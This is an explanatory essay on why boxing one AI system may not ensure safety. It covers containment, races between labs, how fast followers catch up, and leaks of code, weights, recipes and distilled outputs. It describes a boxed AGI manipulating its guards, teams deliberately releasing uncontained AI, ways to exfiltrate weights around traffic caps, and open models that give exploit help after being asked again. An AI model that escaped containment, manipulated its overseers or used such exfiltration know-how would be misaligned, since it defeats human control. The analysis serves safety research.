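# Why containing one AI may not be enough: technological races and leaked source code

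## What containment does, and why a second team matters

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, means keeping an AI system technically isolated so that it can affect the world only through channels its developers allow. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long tried to stop programs from passing confidential data to outsiders. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks). They describe containment as confining such a system to a specific environment and limiting its access to anything outside it. Developers might want this when they have built a capable system whose goals they cannot vouch for. They could study the system, and perhaps use it for some work, before anyone has solved the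 harder problem of giving it goals that would make it safe to release.

A much-discussed form of containment is the Oracle AI, a contained system that only answers questions. Complete isolation would keep even the developers from seeing what happens inside, so a useful contained system needs some channel to the outside, which the developers have to keep narrow and monitor. Sotala and Yampolskiy found a near consensus among the writers they surveyed that outside constraints might buy time with less advanced systems but are useless against a superintelligent one, meaning a system far more intelligent than any human. Most of the debate about containment has therefore focused on whether a sufficiently clever system could get out.

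Even perfect containment would leave another problem, because each team contains only its own system and many teams develop AI. The leader is the team that first reaches a dangerous level of capability, a follower is any team that gets there later, and the lead is the time between the leader and the nearest follower. If a follower builds a similar system and doesn't contain it, the leader's containment may have done little more than delay the danger by the length of the lead.

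### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Containment protects people against one copy of one system, the copy inside the box.
2. Other teams can build a similar system by their own work, or obtain one through a leak (any unauthorised or accidental transfer of the code, the trained model or the know-how behind it).
3. Some of those teams will not contain theirs.

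Conclusion: successful containment by one team is not sufficient for safety.

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that nobody could prevent a follower from building an uncontained system or stop the system once it was built. The leader might be able to do either with the help of its contained AI, and people who defend containment tend to place their hopes in that possibility.

The chance that every AI stays contained falls as more teams build them. If team *i* contains its system with probability *cᵢ*, and the teams succeed or fail independently, the chance that every system stays contained is *c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ*. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) models containment on the layered defences of a nuclear power plant. He counts around 30 measures and assumes that each fails nine times out of ten. All 30 fail with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042, so a team that used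 the whole set would contain its AI with probability of about 0.958. Ten such teams would all succeed with probability of about 0.65. If an eleventh team does not use containment, its *c* is zero, so the chance that all eleven systems stay contained is also zero, whatever the other ten teams do.

Turchin's 0.042 is an illustration, and probably a generous one, since 30 measures guarding the same system are unlikely to fail independently. It is also the chance of full containment rather than of survival, because an uncontained system might be harmless. Whatever the figure, improving the ten careful teams' boxes does not make up for the team without one.

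Almost by definition, containment covers only the copy in the box. Turchin therefore calls it a local solution that cannot make AI safe globally, because some researchers could refuse to use it out of neglect or malice. Whether others can build or obtain a similar system depends on how long the leading team stays ahead and how well it guards its work. The claim that some teams will leave a dangerous system uncontained needs the most defence, since containing it seems clearly in a team's own interest.

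### Why a team would let its AI out

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a post in a series on the different ways AI could become dangerous, Sotala (2016) wrote that it may be of limited benefit for cautious researchers to contain the AI they build if another group later builds one and deliberately sets it free. He gave four motives for setting an AI free.

Sotala lists economic benefit or competitive pressure first and gives it the most space. A company whose AI runs the business directly can decide faster than one whose managers check every step, so a company that closely restricts its AI risks losing to a rival that does not. Sotala expected this pressure to appear while AI systems were still narrow and to grow as they became more general. He conceded that fear of a costly malfunction might hold back large established companies, but thought this would give startups a reason to go further.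 As evidence that firms accept such risks, he pointed to algorithmic trading, where Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch. He saw the same trend in the US military, which was aiming to move from having a person approve each possibly lethal action to having a person supervise the machine and step in if something went wrong.

The other motives do not require a competitor. Some people may think it wrong to confine an AI. Sotala imagined a designer who knows that the system cannot suffer but still comes to see it as something like a child that deserves to act for itself. A team may also be confident that its AI is safe, either because it thinks the system is too weak to do harm or because it believes it has given the system human values. Another motive is desperation, which Sotala took from Miller (2012). Someone who is dying, or on the losing side of a war, might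 free a dangerous AI because a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death. Suppose a government expects to survive with probability 5% if it does nothing and 10% if it releases the AI. If it cares mainly about its own survival, it will release the AI, even though the AI may kill everyone else in the other 90% of cases. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala added criminal or terrorist reasons as a fifth motive.

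All of this is argument by analogy, and some of the analogies are better than others. Knight Capital shows that a firm will risk losing a great deal of money for the sake of speed, but not that a firm would release something it expected to kill its own staff. Rivals give a team a reason to release its AI, but it seems the team must also believe the AI is safe. Sometimes that belief will be right and the release will do no harm, so the argument needs a team that releases its AI and is wrong about its safety. This condition is not hard to meet when several teams judge separately, because one overly optimistic team is enough and the caution of the others does nothing to correct its mistake.

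Sotala and Yampolskiy also note that outside constraints make an AGI less useful to its owners, which makes it less likely that everyone will adopt them. Turchin thinks that a full containment system could occupy hundreds or even thousands of people for years and cost billions of dollars. One partial remedy is the off-the-shelf confinement software that Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest, which a project could install with little effort. It might contain the AI of a team that reaches AGI unexpectedly and has almost no security. But they worry that it would give teams a false sense of having done their duty. It also wouldn't stop a team that wants its AI free.

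### Whether containment helps the careless

On the argument so far, a second team leaves a gap in the protection that the leader provides. Several authors go further and suggest that when some teams take care, careless teams gain an advantage.

If teams are in a race, part of the trouble comes before anyone has a dangerous system. A race here means competition in which being first is worth enough that a team may give up safety for speed. While one team spends months on precautions, another can use that time to pull ahead. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Miller's point that the more developers there are, the more risks all of them are likely to take, since each reasons that if it holds back, somebody else might take the risk first. Later formal models of AI races quantify this tendency.

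In a blog post on whether the future will hold one powerful AI or several, xuenay (2016) observes that successful containment makes several more likely, because the first AIs stay in their boxes while other projects catch up. In the same post, xuenay adds that a single AI becomes the more likely outcome if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few months. Turchin argues that a boxed AI cannot gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in power to dominate everyone else, so it cannot prevent a poorly boxed AI elsewhere from running away. Effective boxing, he writes, therefore "gives an advantage to less safety-oriented projects" (section 5.4).

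That section is the closest Turchin comes to the argument in premises, but he mentions neither races nor leaked source code in it. He raises both elsewhere in the paper for other purposes. When discussing isolation, he warns that an employee with selfish aims or an enemy spy could steal the AI's code without its protections. In section 5.5, he uses the arms race to explain why developers will have neither the time nor the money to build good containment. A reader has to combine the three passages to see how bad the leader's position could be. Its rivals would gain from its caution, might have its code, and would have no time to be careful themselves.

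Turchin's inference is a little hasty, though, because a boxed AI that cannot take over could still benefit its owners. An oracle that answers questions about weapons, markets or computer security could make them very powerful without ever leaving its box. Whether containment handicaps the leader depends on how much the leader can do with answers alone.

### Whether containment researchers already knew

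In January 2018 Sotala returned to the subject on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on risks from AI. A post called *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* (x-risk means existential risk, one that threatens human extinction) advised focusing on technical solutions rather than political or societal ones. Sotala offered Oracle AI as a counterexample. Researchers had tried to make an AI stay in its box, or want to stay there, but he thought this was useless if other people had reasons to let theirs out. A team could try to build a safe superintelligence first, but that meant joining a race that would leave it no time to make the system safe.

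One commenter replied that everybody who had done useful work on Oracle AI was well aware of this, and regarded several organisations having an oracle for a significant time as a world-ending failure. The commenter said they were really asking what a team could achieve if it had the only oracle for six months, and whether that would be enough to save the world.

Sotala answered that he could not find this in their papers. He named four, including *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which analyses how to control an Oracle AI. He complained that they discussed only whether containment was feasible, which left the impression that feasible containment would be enough. The commenter then restated the claim as one about what the researchers believed. In this version, they wanted a safe oracle so that they could quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it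 to reach a good future. The commenter said nobody could put that in a serious academic journal in the 2010s, so the evidence would be in blogs and private letters, and admitted that this made the claim hard to check. Sotala was willing to believe it, but said it only made him more frustrated, because popular discussion still treated "you can't box a superintelligence" as the main objection to Oracle AI when a much more compelling one was available. The commenter thought the researchers had kept quiet because the plan sounds too much like asking to let a few researchers run the universe.

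The paper's abstract and closing passage support Sotala's complaint. In the abstract, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom set out to analyse and criticise methods of control, and they judge that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. The closing passage, which Sotala quoted on the forum, discusses physical controls, the oracle's motivation and how young the field is, and ends by suggesting that superhuman AI may prove survivable. Both passages concern one system and its keepers, and neither mentions a rival team. A reader who took the paper's message from them could easily conclude that successfully containing one AI would be enough.

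Sotala's own 2015 survey with Yampolskiy, published in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*, weakens the commenter's explanation for the silence. It reports Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that the first team to create a question-answering AI could use it to become powerful enough to prevent the creation of other AGIs. This is the six-month plan in outline. The suggestion takes up one sentence of a long paper, which perhaps explains why neither party to the exchange mentioned it.

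### What containment is still worth

A careful team still has reason to contain its system, even if containment by one team is insufficient. The leader's own *c* is one of the factors in the product of probabilities above, and a leader that lets its system out brings the danger forward by the whole length of the lead.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, has a section on why anyone should box an oracle when the box is unlikely to be perfect. One reason is that even imperfect precautions remove some dangers. Another is that the different groups that might build AI could all agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious movements would each want a free-acting AI to follow their own values, so they could never agree on what makes one safe. But for all of them, a safe oracle is an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately.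 If that is right, containment could serve as a common standard among rivals in a way that an AI with built-in values could not. However, groups that agree on what a safe oracle is may still not want one. A group with strong views about how the world should be run has an obvious reason to prefer an agent that will act on those views.

The larger benefit is time. Let *H* be how long containment holds and *L* how long the leader stays ahead. The leader has the shorter of the two, min(*H*, *L*), to arrange something that will still protect people when followers catch up, such as a safer AI, a defence or an agreement with its rivals. If this takes time *T*, containment leads to lasting safety only if min(*H*, *L*) is at least *T*. Otherwise, it delays the danger without reducing it, though the delay is worth having for its own sake.

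The LessWrong post quotes a dialogue on security that contains one guess at *T*. A character estimates that a project careful about security will take at least two years or 50% longer, whichever is less, than a careless one with the same people and tools. That adds 18 months to a system a careless team could build in three years, and two years to one that would take six. If a leader with a dangerous system needs about that long to make it robust, the commenter's six months would be too short in both cases. The estimate comes from a fictional character, who calls it a very optimistic lower bound, so it shows little more than the rough scale of the lead needed.

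Increasing *H* also tends to increase *T*. A tighter box presumably holds longer, but Turchin warns that a very effectively isolated AI would be useful for little beyond abstract mathematics, and a leader that gets less help from its AI needs more time to finish its work. A looser box speeds up the work but makes it more likely that the system gets out first. Even a careful team cannot be sure of *H*, because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy note, a boxed AGI that knew enough about human psychology could still try to manipulate the people guarding it.

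A leader can inspect and repair its own box, but it has much less control over *L*, which depends on how fast other teams work and how much of the leader's work reaches them.

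## How soon another team can follow

A follower can catch up without taking anything from the leader. It can read published research, hire people who used to work for the leader, or wait until the same result costs less. The leader's success also shows that the result is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which other labs realise that they can make the same breakthrough and put their effort into reproducing it.

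One of the essay's cases is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Outsiders knew its broad design but not its exact architecture or training methods, but a small academic team had a rival program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, and by Epoch AI's rough estimate it used about half the computing power. The team got this far without DeepMind's paper on the full method, which came out on the same day as RoseTTAFold.

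Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread in a similar way. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and several labs followed within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in only about two weeks, but adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a post based on a machine-learning benchmark, shows that downloadable models followed much faster than in the previous round. Meta's Llama-3-405B took more than a year to reach the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, while DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable reasoning model that anyone could download, came four months after the preview of o1.

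Neither R1 nor RoseTTAFold fully matched the original. How reassuring that is depends on the capability. A protein program that scores ten points lower is just worse, but a system slightly weaker than a dangerous one may well be dangerous too.

Researchers who change employers take methods with them, both to labs that are behind and to labs that are ahead. Epoch AI mentions researchers moving from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French company with far less computing power, but also notes that the richest labs often poach researchers and pay junior ones about twice what DeepSeek pays. Leading labs also read the research that followers publish.

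### What it costs to come second

Waiting makes catching up cheaper because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Suppose the leader's training run cost *C₀*, and the computing needed for the same result falls by a factor of *k* each year. After *t* years a follower would pay:

*C(t) = C₀ / kᵗ*

With *k* = 3, a run that cost the leader $1 billion would cost about $333 million one year later. The table gives the cost for other values of *k* and other dates. Its last column shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would have to wait.

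| *k* | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Wait until it costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $693 million | $333 million | $111 million | 25 months |
| 6 | $550 million | $167 million | $28 million | 15 months |
| 16 | $397 million | $63 million | $4 million | 10 months |

Estimates of *k* cover this whole range. According to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI puts the gain at a factor of about 3 a year for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Other estimates are around 6 and 16. Results based on 3 and 16 differ by a factor of five after one year and 28 after two, so the formula gives only a rough range. The estimates probably disagree partly because they count different things. A figure for pre-training alone leaves out gains from later stages of training, and Epoch AI thinks the step to reasoning models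 saved much more computing than most other innovations.

Comparing individual models does not give a reliable estimate of *k*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and an updated DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) both score about 142, but R1 took roughly an eighth of the computing to train. An eightfold saving in three months would imply a *k* in the thousands, which is implausible. Most of the difference must come from how well each company uses its computing, differences in what the models do well, or errors in the estimates.

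The formula also makes following look easier than it is in some ways. A better method lowers a follower's costs only once the follower knows about it. Some methods, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more the larger the training run, so they help the richest labs most. The final training run is also only part of the cost. Labs use most of their computing for experiments, and Epoch AI points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If copying were easy, they could skip most of those experiments.

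Once a model exists, the hardware needed to run an equally good one also shrinks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year.

### How long leads have lasted

The simplest measure is how long one model stays in first place. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, Epoch AI reported in July 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

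Seven weeks underestimates a company's lead, because a company that replaces its own best model is still ahead. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts only 12 times when the lead passed from one lab to another. Being in first place also doesn't show how far ahead a company is.

Open-weight models give better evidence on that distance. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download. Their lag behind the leading models therefore shows roughly how long a capability takes to become available to every team with suitable hardware, including careless teams.

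In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the world's best models. For each day since the start of the year, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as matching an older one that it beats in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled benchmark results. When the researchers required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

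The average gap in score was 8 points. Epoch AI has also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Much the same data can therefore support an estimate of four, six or seven months, depending on how strictly one defines catching up. In Epoch AI's comparison by country, which includes closed Chinese models, China has lagged the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

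These lags are short for companies with so little computing power. A follower that can spend a tenth as much on a training run would be 10 to 25 months behind if it relied only on falling costs. Copied ideas and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) presumably explain some of the difference. Followers may also look closer on benchmarks than they are.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. The higher figure comes mainly from a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.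 GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Newer figures are similar. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI limited to cyber tests. Lyptus Research, which measures how long a task would take a human expert, found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Taken together, the figures show no clear trend, since the cyber gap AISI measured narrowed while Epoch AI's general gap grew from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months.

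### Why a benchmark gap is not a gap in dangerous capability

These numbers don't measure how long one team would be the only one with a dangerous AI. The ECI covers many skills, most of them harmless, and a leader may be much further ahead in one skill than overall. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. AISI warns that its cyber results allow no inferences about other capabilities, so the lag in designing pathogens or deceiving human overseers could be longer or shorter.

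Some followers' models also do better on tests than in use. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The AI newsletter Interconnects suspects that another popular index has similar problems and makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Both points suggest that the true gap is wider than the published one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

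A more basic problem is that these comparisons mostly use release dates. A contained AI has not been released, so the gap between releases leaves out the time it spends contained. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. If a leading lab holds back a system for six months before releasing it, its lead is six months longer than the published gap, unless followers are holding back systems too.

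Averages are also a poor guide to sudden jumps. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest increases in cyber capability it had ever recorded, in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it declined to predict whether open-weight models would match them on the usual schedule. Safety depends on when a follower's system becomes dangerous, and it can be dangerous while still far behind the leader's.

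### The least cautious team decides

The number of followers also matters. In 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 72 active projects in 37 countries that were trying to build AGI, but this count gives a tiny project the same weight as a company with billions to spend. Indexes such as the ECI are more useful because they show how many companies have reached a given level of capability.

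GPT-5, for example, scores 150 on the index. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and by late May 2026 at least five other companies had models that scored at least as high: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba. The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact order means little. Moonshot's model, Kimi K2.6, is open-weight, so after its release in April 2026 other teams mainly needed enough hardware to run a system at about GPT-5's level.

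If *n* independent teams each contain their systems with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.95, the chance that all succeed is about 77% for five teams and about 60% for ten. With 14 teams, at least one AI is more likely than not to get out. For ten teams to have a 95% chance of all succeeding, each would need about a 99.5% chance of success.

The 60% figure assumes that the ten teams fail independently, which is a strong assumption. If they all use the same containment software and it has one fatal flaw, they all succeed or all fail, and the chance that all succeed is 95%. If no two teams ever fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 50%. So 60% is much nearer the pessimistic end of the range. Real teams read the same papers and hire the same people, so their failures probably partly overlap. An early failure that did limited damage might also frighten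 the rest into being more careful. However, the formula holds *p* fixed as *n* grows, which is too optimistic if competition makes every team less careful.

The result also depends on the assumption that all teams are equally careful. If nine teams each have a 0.99 chance of success and one has a 0.59 chance, the average is still 0.95, but the chance that all ten succeed falls from 60% to about 54%. Cutting the nine careful teams' failure rate to a tenth would raise that chance to about 58%, while improving the careless team to 0.95 would raise it to about 87%.

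One reason to expect a much worse team is that the worst of ten teams is usually worse than the worst of two. Falling costs also let in teams that can't afford large security departments, and teams that are behind may take greater risks to catch up.

Recent open-weight models provide some evidence, although it concerns safeguards against misuse rather than containment. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks but complied when asked again a few times. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 helped with building exploits and with attacks without pushback when AISI and CAISI examined it, The Decoder reports. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that users can sometimes remove an open model's guardrails, and that tracing or destroying every copy of a dangerous one is almost impossible. Outside checks may not make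 up for weak safeguards, at least in the United States, where the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A developer that skips these fairly cheap precautions seems unlikely to pay for a serious containment system, though it might if the AI threatened its own staff. Followers can copy safety methods as well as capabilities, provided the leader publishes them. That would raise *p* only for teams that want to be careful.

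### What could make a lead longer

Chinese companies have not fallen further behind, and Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this is because the gap in computing, though large, has not changed much. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation together can make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and the disadvantage may grow. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would move further ahead. A leader can also stop selling access to its best model, which would make distillation harder.

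American companies are building data centres on a vast scale, while export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between the two countries may be widening. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is less sure about the longer run, because Chinese companies could smuggle chips, rent them abroad or learn to make better ones.

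AI that speeds up AI research could make a bigger difference. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind on the ECI and both sides gain 14 points a year, which makes the gap about seven months. If the leader then uses its own AI to double its pace for a year while the follower's pace stays the same, the gap grows to 22 points, or about 19 months at the follower's pace. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider the extreme case, an intelligence explosion in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. They think this could give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals, but they cite analysts who expect espionage to make any such advantage short-lived.

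It is unclear how long the follower's pace would stay the same. A follower seven months behind soon has an AI as good as the one that sped up the leader, and can use it to speed up its own research. The lead keeps growing only if each new generation helps research much more than the last one did, or if the follower lacks the computing power to run its AI at scale. Both are possible. Epoch AI describes the present gains from AI-assisted research as noticeable at most, and expects that to change within a few years.

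### The time needed and the lead

Containment gives lasting protection only if the box holds and the time the leader needs to make other teams' systems safe or harmless, *T*, is shorter than the lead, *L*:

*T < L*

At the pace of recent years, *L* would be a few weeks to a few months if measured to the nearest rival, and perhaps four to seven months if measured to the first comparable system that anyone can download. If the nearest rival is also careful, the leader has until the first careless team catches up. Even so, a plan that needs 18 months or two years would take far too long, and a six-month plan would need some luck. A leader whose AI speeds up its research might lengthen *L* and shorten *T*, but only if it is willing to rely on work done by the system it is trying to contain.

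The leader's lead should be counted from when its system becomes dangerous, which may be well before the leader realises it. Every month the leader spends finding out what the system can do uses up a month of that lead.

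## What a leak gives to the team that receives it

In writing about AI from the 2000s and early 2010s, "source code" usually meant the AI itself. Many people pictured AGI as a program written line by line, so anyone who copied the files would have a working AI. One worry was that a spy would steal the code when it was almost ready and launch a copy first, without the precautions its developers had planned.

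A current AI system has several parts, and any of them can leak without the others. Source code now means the programs that train a model, run it or equip it with tools. The model's weights store what it has learned, and the code contains none of it. Algorithmic knowledge, meaning the methods and training recipes, is partly in the code, partly in documents and partly in researchers' heads. What the receiving team can do depends heavily on which parts it gets.

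A team that receives leaked source code gets the system without its containment. Containment consists of isolated machines, narrow communication channels and people who watch them, and none of these are in the files. The receiving team has to build its own containment or run the system without any, even if the leading team's containment works perfectly.

### Training code and algorithmic knowledge

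A team that obtains the leader's recipe still has to train a model. It needs chips, data and people who can keep a large training run going, and code written for one company's machines may need a lot of work before it runs on another's. But the team skips the search for the recipe. Experiments take up most of a lab's computing, so a document that explains which ones worked could save the team more computing than the final training run uses.

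How much time this saves depends on when the leak happens. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead, and the follower would need nine of those months to discover the leader's methods and three to train its own system. If the methods leak on the day the leader's system is ready, the follower can start training at once and the lead shrinks to three months. If they leak *d* months after that day, the follower has already done part of the search, and the lead in months is:

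*L = d + 3*

This holds for any *d* between −3 and 9. A leak six months after the leader finishes leaves a lead of nine months, and a leak nine months after changes nothing. A leak three months before the leader finishes leaves no lead if the follower has its hardware ready. People have long worried about stolen code, but the thief now has to do its own training.

A leader whose plan for making other teams' systems safe takes six months would have plenty of time with a 12-month lead but far too little with a three-month lead. The example assumes that the follower understands the recipe immediately. If the follower needs two months to get the methods working, a leak on the first day leaves the leader five months. The split between nine months and three is invented, and a real leader would find it hard to work out how its own lead divides.

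A team that receives a leaked method gets safeguards only if the leaked material includes safety methods, and it still has to choose to use them. Nobody can take the method back, because researchers can't unlearn it, but it loses value as other teams discover it themselves.

### Model weights

Stolen weights save the receiver the training run as well as the search, so they can wipe out almost the whole lead. The receiver still needs hardware, software that can run the model and a few competent engineers, and it may need some of the leader's code if the model has an unusual design. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. One server with eight high-end AI chips has roughly that much memory, so a small company could buy or rent what it needs to run one copy. The leader can run thousands of copies, so it keeps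 an advantage in scale.

Leaked weights come without the box that contained the model or any filters that screened what users asked and what the model answered. They do include the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but users can sometimes remove these, as Perrigo notes of open-weight models. The copy also keeps whatever made the leader contain the original, such as goals the leader could not vouch for. A new model trained from a leaked recipe might turn out differently, for better or worse. As with leaked methods, the leader has no hope of recalling the weights once anyone has made further copies.

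The main obstacle for a thief is the file's size. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection speed gives the time needed to send it. For comparison, the table includes a real model, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to The Information.

| Parameters | File at one byte each | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
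|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 2.8 trillion | 2.8 terabytes | 6.2 hours | 259 days |

This is why defenders cap the outgoing traffic from machines that hold weights. With a cap of one megabit per second, a thief would need three months to send the smaller file, and somebody might notice the transfer in that time. The delay also makes the theft less worthwhile. If open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, the thief would get the stolen model only about a month before they could download something comparable.

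A cap is weaker than it looks, though. A thief who stores each parameter in half a byte halves the transfer time, usually with some loss of quality. An employee could bypass the cap by copying the terabyte to a pocket-sized drive. A cap also does almost nothing to protect algorithmic knowledge. A 100-kilobyte document, long enough to describe a training method in detail, would pass through the same one-megabit connection in less than a second.

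### Agent software and internal documents

Agent software is the code around a model that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work through a long task without a person directing each step. A team that receives leaked agent software still needs a model. If it uses the leader's model through the leader's paid service, the leader can cut it off, but the team may be able to connect the software to a different model. The leak probably saves a competent rival weeks or months of engineering rather than years, because the rival can already learn a lot by using the product.

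Agent software does include some safeguards, such as checks that require permission before the model runs a risky command. The receiver can delete them, and can also study them to find weaknesses in the leader's product. The leader can repair those weaknesses once it knows about the leak, but it can't take back the design.

A team can use leaked internal documents and test results without any hardware. A list of failed experiments saves a rival from repeating them. A test result may reveal that a contained system can do something nobody thought possible, and that alone can prompt other labs to pursue it. Containment normally hides how far the leading team has got, so this kind of leak could start the race that team was trying to avoid. It could save a rival anywhere from no time to most of the time its own search would have taken.

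Documents can also have the opposite effect. A rival that reads why the leader contained its system might decide to contain its own. But it would not have the leader's containment system, and it might doubt the leader's warnings if it thought they were exaggerated to keep others away.

### Model outputs and distillation

A follower can distil a stronger model without a break-in, by training its own model on the answers the stronger one gives to ordinary users. AI companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that distillation bypasses those defences because it does not need the weights.

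Originally, distillation meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next word. Companies' paid services don't reveal those probabilities, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so followers train on the larger model's text instead. CNAS lists four ways to do this: having the stronger model invent new training tasks and examples, write out its reasoning, remove errors from existing data, or grade the weaker model's attempts.

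Containment therefore has to cover an AI's answers as well as the AI itself. Outsiders cannot distill a system that answers only its own developers. But if the owners of an Oracle AI sold its answers to the public, those answers would help competitors train their own systems, even if the Oracle itself remained contained.

#### How much text followers have collected

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The three companies concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

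SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made between 22 April and 5 June 2026, to operators linked to Alibaba. SCSP, another American think tank, cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts. OpenAI made similar accusations in a February 2026 letter to Congress, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The article adds that many people accuse the American companies of training on others' data without permission. China's government rejects the distillation claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

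If the counts are right, the exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained a lot of text. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates in Interconnects that they came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At about four bytes per token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, about as much data as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The text left through Anthropic's ordinary service, where a cap on traffic would also cut off paying customers.

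CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1, and says that even a third of the collected text would be orders of magnitude larger. By the figures, an equal third would be 8 to 21 times as large, but the shares were far from equal. At Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek got at most about four billion tokens, less than the R1 set, and he expects a negligible effect on its next model.

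#### What distillation adds

Small experiments show that distillation can work very well. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the written-out reasoning of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training that included the reasoning. The reasoning helped much less on the harder MATH problems, raising the score from 11% with answers alone to between 12% and 16%.

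A model that gets fewer than one in a hundred school problems right may not be formatting its answers properly, so part of the jump could come from learning the format. Results on the harder test suggest that less skill was transferred. Summaries of the reasoning still helped, though less than the full text, so a company can't fully protect itself by showing users only a summary.

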